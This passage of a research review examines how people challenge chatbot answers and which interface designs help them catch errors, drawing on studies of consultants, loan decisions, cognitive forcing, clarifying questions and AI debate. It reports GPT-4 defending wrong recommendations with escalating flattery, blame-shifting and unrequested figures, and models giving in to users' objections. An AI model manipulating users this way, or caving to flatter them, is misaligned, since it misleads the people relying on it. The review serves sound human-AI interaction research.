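| Recommended the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating for coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and wrote more persuasive recommendations than those without it, but fewer of them chose the right brand. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer rated even wrong recommendations as more coherent when the consultant had used GPT-4, so a manager reading one would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

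Several of the same researchers later examined what GPT-4 wrote when consultants questioned its suggestions. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh summarises their working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and reports that the more the consultants challenged GPT-4, the harder it defended its original recommendation.

Accounts of this study give different sample sizes. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, while Walsh gives 72. The figures are consistent if 244 is everyone who had GPT-4 (119 + 125) and 72 is the number who tried to validate its output. Skills4Good AI, a training company, counts 132 validation attempts, or nearly two for each of the 72.

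Walsh also gives a total of 4,339 prompts, which probably covers all 244 consultants, at about 18 each. If the 72 had written them all, they would have averaged 60 each in a task that took about half an hour. If the total does cover all 244, only about 3% of the prompts were attempts to validate an answer, assuming one prompt per attempt.

The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies using Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion. Appeals to credibility (*ethos*) included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, showing calculations, and shifting blame, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (*logos*) included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion (*pathos*) included praising the consultant's judgement and using "we".

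They also describe GPT-4 escalating in three stages. It first added statistics and other information to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised transparency without changing its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of all three kinds of appeal. The publisher's summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on the same study, describes large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, enough to overwhelm users into overriding their own expert judgement.

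These categories describe the form of a reply, not its accuracy. A careful analyst with a sound recommendation would also answer a doubt by showing calculations and comparing the options. Whether such a reply misleads the user depends on whether the recommendation and the new figures were correct.

### Did the challenges help?

Graders marked every consultant's recommendation right or wrong, which gave the researchers a measure of decision quality. But Walsh gives no accuracy figures for the 72 consultants who challenged GPT-4, so the escalation alone doesn't show that their challenges led to worse decisions.

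A companion paper, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an answer by comparing different ways of working with GPT-4. It divides the 244 consultants into three groups. "Cyborgs" (60%) talked with GPT-4 throughout the task, and their methods included pushing back and asking it to check its work. "Centaurs" (14%) kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for selected parts of it. "Self-automators" (27%) handed over almost everything. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of the self-automators submitted GPT-4's output unchanged.

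Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Candelon and colleagues add that when cyborgs asked GPT-4 to validate its own work, its confident defence of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. Centaurs asked narrower questions. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.

The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of arguing. Cyborgs did many things besides push back, and at most half of the 146 or so cyborgs can have been among the 72. The consultants also chose how they worked, so the 34 or so centaurs may simply have been better at this kind of case. It would be most useful to compare consultants who argued with GPT-4 with those who accepted its output, but neither Candelon and colleagues nor Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, says whether cyborgs were more accurate than self-automators.

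Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the model, GPT-4, dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 was defending a reasonable opinion, as a business student might against a professor. Downes also argues that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer.

The age of the model is a serious limitation, because the consultants with AI used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and models released since then differ widely in how they respond to doubt. The objection that the case didn't clearly point to one brand is weaker, because 84% of the consultants without AI recommended the brand the designers considered right. People trained at the same firm may share a mistaken view, but that much agreement suggests the materials did point to one brand.

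Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture", in which a person checks an AI's work, "is compromised". That claim is stronger than the results support. About 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 still recommended the right brand. If GPT-4 usually began with the wrong one, as the experiment's designers intended, many consultants must have overruled it or steered it to a better answer.

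### "It convinced me"

Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance by planting errors in GPT-4's replies and counting how many remained in participants' work. The 77 participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine alongside the chat. The researchers gave GPT-4 a wrong ranking of the survival items, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and told it to justify them if anyone asked.

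A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups in which people relied on GPT-4 unusually heavily or lightly. For the survival rankings, they measured over-reliance by how much worse a person did with GPT-4 than without it.

In the ranking task, nine participants, all of whom over-relied heavily on the AI, paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat as they composed a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who had discussed the disagreement with GPT-4 reported, "it convinced me".

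As advocates of free questioning hope users will, these users noticed a possible problem and raised it, and some explained why they disagreed. But GPT-4 had instructions to keep the error, so *r* in the formula was zero and questioning it could only weaken their doubts or leave them unchanged. The researchers note that these participants did not look for evidence elsewhere, perhaps because of the time limit.

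Participants with low over-reliance more often began by reading the task and forming their own view. One had "an idea in mind" of what the summary should say and rewrote GPT-4's text to fit. Another asked GPT-4 about conditions on the moon and how each item might be used, then used the answers to rank the items alone instead of asking GPT-4 to settle a disagreement.

The evidence for this contrast is weak. The nine participants came from one of many groupings that the software produced. A pause in mouse and keyboard activity does not always mean doubt. Each participant had a single over-reliance score for the whole task, so the data can't show that a particular question led someone to accept a particular error. People who knew more about survival or cared more about the task may have been more likely both to form their own view and to catch mistakes.

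### Asking an AI to explain itself

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) gives firmer evidence about cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned to different ways of questioning an AI. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, methods that show how a system reached its output. Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again.

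A control group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which details about the applicant had mattered most. A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from menus. In a fourth group, the chatbot also related its explanations to the reasons participants had given for their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

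| | Control | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Menu chatbot using participants' reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time taken | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 45 minutes | 62 minutes |

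All four kinds of explanation made participants much more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The menu chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so conversation itself may have done little harm. The GPT-4 chatbot was significantly worse than the dashboard, although the researchers added that group after registering their plan for the experiment.

The menu chatbot also made people significantly more willing than the control group to give up their own wrong answers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. By the averages in the table, the AI must be right in more than about 58% of disagreements for the menu chatbot to improve on no explanation, and in more than about 78% for the GPT-4 chatbot to do so. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored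 below the AI's own accuracy of 70%.

Participants with the menu chatbots reported slightly better understanding and higher trust than those with the dashboard, but the differences were not statistically significant. The results therefore only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational assistant outperformed the dashboard on both measures. Participants with either a dashboard or a menu chatbot did find the AI significantly more understandable and predictable than the control group did.

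He and colleagues also tested how well participants understood the AI by comparing the details they considered most important with those that had influenced it. The GPT-4 chatbot group spent the longest on the task but did significantly worse on this test than the other groups that received explanations. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have received an explanation believe they understand more than they do.

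Everyone in this experiment formed a view before seeing the AI's prediction, and most of those with explanations still gave up right answers when the AI was wrong. This suggests that answering first isn't enough to protect people. The careful users in the survival and summary tasks may have done well because they had better reasons for their first view, or because they kept checking the AI's replies against it.

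In most of their questions here, people asked for an explanation and did not object. The chatbots explained a prediction made by a separate program and could not revise it, so even a participant who found a flaw could not get it corrected.

### When conversation improves the work

Conversation with an AI can also improve decisions. In the loan experiment, the menu chatbot helped participants give up their own wrong answers, a benefit that researchers would miss if they counted only over-reliance. In earlier work by Slack and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, participants used TalkToModel, another conversational assistant that explains an AI's predictions. Most preferred it and performed better with it.

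The other 385 consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, a task that GPT-4 could do well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that graders scored their work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the prompting guide. The guide slightly improved results here, but consultants who received it for the brand case did no better and perhaps worse. Learning to get more out of an AI may not help people recognise when it is wrong.

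The shoe task doesn't isolate the value of arguing, because consultants could benefit from GPT-4's first draft without questioning it. TalkToModel and the loan chatbot mostly answered requests for explanations. The evidence that conversation helps therefore mainly concerns getting information and drafts from an AI, with little about what happens when a user tells the AI it is wrong.

### Why some AIs give way and others persuade

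Scripted tests often show models abandoning correct answers when a user objects, but the model the consultants used kept its recommendation. The experiments' designs could explain much of this difference.

| | Model and task | How people challenged it | Could the answer change? | Evidence outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran | Small open model, trivia | Scripted doubts and rival answers | Yes | No human user |
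| Kim and Khashabi | Eight models, multiple choice | Scripted rebuttals | Yes | No human user |
| Consultants study | GPT-4, choice of brand | Fact-checks, inconsistencies and disagreement | Yes | Spreadsheet and interview notes |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, ranking, summary and trip | Participants' own questions | No, by instruction | Article and search engine |
| He and colleagues | Loan predictor explained by a dashboard or chatbot | Requests for explanations | No, by design | Applicant's details |

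In two of the three experiments with human users, the researchers fixed the AI's answer in advance. Jones, Wong and colleagues did the same in their experiment, instructing GPT-5 to argue for a set answer. These studies show how people respond to an AI that sticks to its answer, but not how often an AI would do so. Only the consultants used a model that could change its answer.

Their task also gave GPT-4 more ways to concede than a multiple-choice question, where a model can agree with the user only by changing its answer. A brand recommendation rests on many figures and judgements, so GPT-4 could apologise for one error, thank the consultant and still recommend the same brand. Readers might call this yielding or stubbornness, depending on whether they noticed only the apology or only the conclusion.

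The type of challenge probably matters too. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, models gave way most often when the user named the answer they wanted. When someone asks an AI to justify or double-check a recommendation without naming an alternative, the easiest way to satisfy the request is to supply more justification. The same tendency to please could then lead an AI to give in to the first kind of user but defend its recommendation to the second. The researchers could test this by comparing GPT-4's replies to consultants who proposed another brand with its replies to those who only asked it to check.

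If an AI gives in when challenged, it does the most harm to users who are wrong, because it confirms their mistake, whereas if it argues back, it most harms those who are right but unsure.

Evidence from outside the chat can protect both kinds of user if it is relevant to the error. The search engine beside the chat could not help participants who raised their doubts with GPT-4 instead. In the brand case, a consultant could have checked every figure against the spreadsheet, found the arithmetic correct and still recommended the wrong brand, because the details that changed the answer were in the interview notes.

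## Which interface designs turn objections into corrected errors?

Designers have tried to help users notice errors, voice doubts, get useful replies and make good final decisions, but a design that helps with one step can make another worse. A design that prompts people to look for mistakes may also lead them to reject correct advice, and if a design improves the AI's answers, people may read them less carefully.

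### Thinking before reading the advice

Cognitive forcing designs are meant to help people notice errors by making them think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. For example, an interface might hold the answer back for a while or ask for the user's own answer first. Someone who has already formed a view can compare it with the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to cut the carbohydrates by choosing an ingredient to replace and a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace for three-quarters of the meals. Each person tried two set-ups, such as working alone, seeing the AI's suggestion immediately, or getting it through a forcing design.

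| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately cut accuracy from 49% to 8%, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss. Across all meals, forcing made no real difference to accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse on the meals the AI got right. A rough calculation from these figures is that about 67% chose the right ingredient for those meals with forcing and 72% without it, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some correct advice.

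The benefit depended partly on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. People found the forcing designs more complex but no more mentally demanding. Popularity is a poor guide to safety here, because the people who most trusted the AI and most wanted to keep using it did worse when it was wrong.

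Answering first does not reliably protect people, as the loan experiment by He and colleagues showed. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for people with diabetes before they saw an AI's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%). In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

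### Questions in place of explanations

An AI that finds a flaw in an argument can explain it or ask a question that leads the user to it. Suppose a user reads that a new road reduced accidents in a town. The AI could say that the claim doesn't account for a national decline in accidents, or it could ask, "Did accidents also fall in towns without a new road?" and leave the user to notice the problem.

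*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which explanations framed as questions helped people recognise flawed claims better than ordinary explanations did. Such questions should work best when the user can reason out the answer. For example, most people can work out why a claim about one town needs a comparison with other towns, but they can't work out the maximum dose of a drug by reasoning alone.

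Chen and colleagues also tested AI-generated questions meant to make people reflect on the AI's meal suggestions. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, and by the researchers' measure they gave users more information to process than any of the other five designs. But only 18 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The content of the questions matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Others had to say how the result would change if the AI altered a key step. A third group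 did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The evidence therefore supports choosing assumptions over "what if" questions more strongly than it supports using either. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. None of the designs significantly changed how often people rejected sound plans, and looking for assumptions did not increase reported mental effort.

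Asking what a plan assumes directs attention to the plan itself, where the error is, whereas a "what if" question directs it to a plan the AI did not propose. This may explain the result, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Reasoning laid out for checking

Designers can also make the AI's reasoning easier to inspect. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) redesigned an AI's solutions to mathematical word problems with this aim. Each step contained everything a reader needed to verify it, and a click showed which earlier steps it relied on. Users could attach a correction to the step they thought was wrong, and the AI would keep the steps before it and redo the rest. The design therefore addresses how users notice errors, how they voice objections and how the AI responds.

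Schröppel tested it with 80 people, who each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong. The control group saw the AI's ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Redesigned reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 37 |
| Solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 68% | 62% |
| Participants who recognised at least one mistake | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong solutions they got corrected | 60% | 36% |
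| Rated usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Rated ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 6.1 |

People found the redesigned reasoning significantly more useful and easier to use, but they did no better with it. They classified slightly fewer solutions correctly (guessing would have given 50%) and got fewer mistakes corrected. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the correction rates come from only 37 people in total. The classification score combines missed errors with false alarms, so it can't show which caused the lower figure.

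The length of the redesigned solutions may have cancelled out the benefits of the layout. They were about three times as long because each step had to repeat information that ordinary reasoning leaves implicit. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. Checking a long, careful solution to a short word problem may take as much effort as solving it. The same approach might help with work that takes hours to redo. *AI Watchdog* also describes a design that made users better at verifying and steering the AI's output by splitting a data analysis into goals and assumptions they could edit.

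### Suggested questions

Some users sense that something is wrong but don't know what to ask. An interface could suggest questions, as a question prompt list does for patients, to help users voice a doubt and find its cause.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested questions that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answers. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-option problems on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each problem, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the problem online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received up to six suggested questions, such as what a particular Lojban word means, each with a priority.

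The suggestions did not improve accuracy. Participants who received them got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those who did not. Suggestions made participants slower to accept GPT-4's answer when it was right but not when it was wrong, so any extra caution was applied to the wrong answers. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did significantly worse. This disadvantage disappeared among the remaining 39, who received a bonus for each right answer and had more freedom over how long to search.

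Poor suggestions may explain much of this. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An AI that has misunderstood a question may also be bad at suggesting questions that would expose the misunderstanding. Participants put the suggested questions to a search engine rather than to GPT-4, so the study doesn't directly test whether suggestions would help people object in a chat. But its results suggest that giving people more questions to ask helps little unless the questions concern the error.

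### When the AI asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. These questions give users an easy way to describe their needs, and might prepare them to object if the answer ignores those needs. Zheng and colleagues tested this possibility.

Their 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. For half of the participants, the AI first asked about their preferences on two of the three parts. In two of each person's three decisions, the AI's answer broke one requirement. For example, it might recommend a lock that the user could install without help, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within a week. This produced 540 answers, 360 of them with a planted error.

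| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the planted error | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the AI (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Clarifying questions made people more satisfied, quicker to finish reading and more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended. All three effects were statistically significant, but the difference in how often people named the error was not.

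People were more likely to miss errors in the parts of an answer that the AI had asked about. They named 23% of the errors in those parts and 37% of the errors in the part it had not asked about, nearly the same share as people who received no questions. They accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part the AI had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Someone who has discussed installing a lock may feel that the matter is settled, or may see that the answer respects their preference and stop reading. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the AI always tailored the covered parts to what the user had said.

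Most of the unneeded changes people requested were matters of taste, and clarifying questions reduced these requests from 19% to 11%. The higher acceptance of correct answers does not show that the questions prevented mistaken objections, because people wrongly claimed an error in only about 1% of cases with or without them.

Participants also kept quiet about some errors they had apparently seen. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each planted error and asked whether people had noticed it. People said they had noticed 162 of the 360, but they had named only 72% of those when asked what they wanted to change. Hindsight may have inflated the number they claimed to have noticed. Still, some users seem to let a known error pass even when they only have to type a sentence to object.

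Zheng and colleagues suggest that the AI follow its answer with a question, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the user's deadline. They did not test this design, which would turn attention back to the requirement that people overlooked.

### Asking the user for a reason

An interface can also improve the AI's response by helping the user make a more specific objection. When a user types "Are you sure?", the interface could prompt them to say which statement seems wrong and why, then send the fuller objection to the AI. Scripted tests give some support for this design, since models generally correct more errors when a challenge contains useful information about the error.

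Asking users for a reason may improve their own judgement less. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who had to enter their own assessment became more engaged but not significantly more accurate. The prompt also needs a sensible option for users who have no reason ready. In the fact-checking interface of *Show me the evidence* (2026), users who see the AI's verdict can either use it or choose to do more research, and then indicate what information they based the decision on. Choosing more research lets them act on a doubt without claiming that the AI is wrong.

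The AI must also check the reason a user gives, because the user's theory may be mistaken. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing problems that considers a user's proposed cause but gives it no weight until later observations support it. In ten test cases, adding a plausible but wrong guess lowered the system's average score only from 80 to 76. But because all ten guesses were wrong, a system that ignored users completely would also have done well. A fair comparison would include users who had guessed correctly.

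Another option is to make the side-by-side comparison that Kim and Khashabi recommend in a new conversation that contains none of the earlier argument. The evidence for it comes from scripted tests without users.

Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues offers a hint of how fresh conversations might help people. In the experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban. They were advised to ask for specific facts and to test each possible answer separately, resetting the conversation in between. In 72 cases, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different lines of questioning, or did both.

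Everyone received the same advice, so the experiment does not show that resetting the conversation caused these successes. The method also depends on the model being inconsistent. As Recchia and colleagues point out, it would fail if the model were consistently wrong, because a second conversation would repeat the error and make it look more credible.

### Sources and outside checks

A source helps the user make the final decision because they can consult it whether or not the AI changes its answer. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made people rely on the model more. But both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A user who rejects a wrong answer after reading a source may not need to ask anything, but one who only sees a link may feel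 that someone has already checked the answer.

Users may also fail to check sources for answers they already agree with. For *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees of a technology company who had discussed a work problem with several AI agents. The employees trusted suggestions that matched what they were already considering, and wanted sources or explanations for unfamiliar ones. They also said they wanted the tool to challenge them. If people open sources only when an answer surprises them, they will miss the errors they share with the AI.

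Checking an answer outside the chat has a similar weakness. In the study with 106 freelancers, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, an answer about surgery might describe the anatomy correctly but recommend the wrong operation.

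Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also got 73% right. Two of them outscored all 106 freelancers and two did worse than nearly all the freelancers, so the average of such a small group is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. A useful next study would test whether people search better if they see the AI's answer only afterwards.

The wording of the advice can also leave more of the decision to the user. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended a choice, participants sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the biased AI only flagged information about the case, their decisions were as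 unbiased as they were without AI advice. Descriptive wording protects people who would have decided well alone, but it may help much less when they don't know what the information implies.

### A second model that argues the other side

In an AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The second model raises objections, so the judge doesn't have to think of them or voice them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it.

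*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared consultancy, in which judges hear one advisor, with debate on claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, about 64% of judgements were right beforehand in both groups. These judges abandoned about 36% of their right answers after consultancy (22.9% of all judgements) and about 13% after debate (8.6% of all judgements). Judges who were sceptical of the scientific consensus responded similarly to both.

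A larger, more recent study supports debate less clearly than its main result suggests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant.

| | Right before | Right after |
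|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rose significantly after debate and did not change significantly after consultancy. But the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups of that size the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. Voting gave the best results, but it requires several people to judge the same question.

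Both studies also gave consultancy a harder task than a real chatbot faces. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant the true answer in half of the sessions and the false one in the rest, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a user who always believes it will be too. Debate would then be worth using only if it made users right more than 90% of the time, and there would be few errors to correct.

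Recchia and colleagues made the comparison more realistic by letting the advisor give its own answer. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, which had originally answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Their final answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than GPT-3.5 alone.

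Seeing both arguments made people more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, without clearly making them less accurate when it was right. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also left people less confident in a model that was usually right, and their stated probabilities matched the truth slightly less well. It also takes time. A debate in the study by Carro and colleagues could run to 600 words, which is a lot to read for a simple question such as when an office closes.

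An AI judge could save users that reading, but the results vary with the model. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### An interface for a question about medicine

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to take levofloxacin three times a day instead of once. The patient in rural China caught the same mistake by reading the instructions, and an interface could help other patients do so.

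Before answering, the AI asks whether the patient has the leaflet and, if so, how often it says to take the medicine. The patient can skip this step. The answer then appears as a few short statements that name the medicine and say how much to take, how many times a day and for how long. Each statement links to the source passage that is supposed to support it.

The patient presses a button marked "Are you sure?" and is shown a prompt to select the statement that seems wrong and one of three reasons: it conflicts with something the patient has read, it doesn't fit the patient's circumstances, or it just seems odd. The patient selects "three times a day" and photographs the leaflet. Instead of "Are you sure?", the interface sends the chatbot a specific objection, such as: "The answer says three times a day. The leaflet for this medicine says once a day. Which is correct, and could anything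 explain the difference?"

A model in a fresh context receives the original question, the two answers in random order, and the text of the leaflet labelled as a reference. The prompt does not identify which answer came from the chatbot. The patient then sees the relevant line of the leaflet beside both answers, with the strongest one-sentence argument for each. Because a doctor can have a reason to depart from the leaflet, the interface also advises the patient to confirm the dose with a pharmacist before taking more.

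If the chatbot had correctly said once a day, the same steps would keep it from abandoning the right answer. A patient who remembers taking amoxicillin three times a day might doubt it, and a challenge without evidence could lead the chatbot to agree with the patient. Checking the leaflet would settle the question. A patient who says only that the answer seems odd would see the linked passage and a suggestion of where to look in the leaflet, and the chatbot would not reconsider until the patient gave it new information.

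| Part of the interface | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the leaflet before answering | Forcing helped in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues but failed elsewhere | Similar designs tested, mixed results |
| Splits the answer into short statements | Schröppel found no gain in accuracy from longer, self-contained steps | Inference that short ones would do better |
| Turns "Are you sure?" into a specific objection | Models correct more errors after informative feedback | Objections tested on models; the form is inference |
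| Compares both answers in a fresh context | Models usually judge better side by side | Tested on models, not with users |
| Shows the leaflet beside the answers | Sources helped people reject wrong answers | Sources tested with users; this layout is inference |
| Gives the best case for each answer | Both-sides arguments helped when the AI was wrong, according to Recchia and colleagues | Longer arguments tested; one sentence is inference |
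| Sends the patient to a pharmacist | None of these experiments | Inference |

Nobody has tested the whole combination, and its parts could interfere with each other. The greatest risk is the extra effort. Objecting to a chatbot is easy partly because a user can do it in three words, and a form with a list of reasons may put off a patient who is only slightly uneasy. A trial could give half its participants this interface and the other half an ordinary chat, with the same mixture of right and wrong doses. Researchers would need to record which doses people finally chose and how many left the form unfinished.
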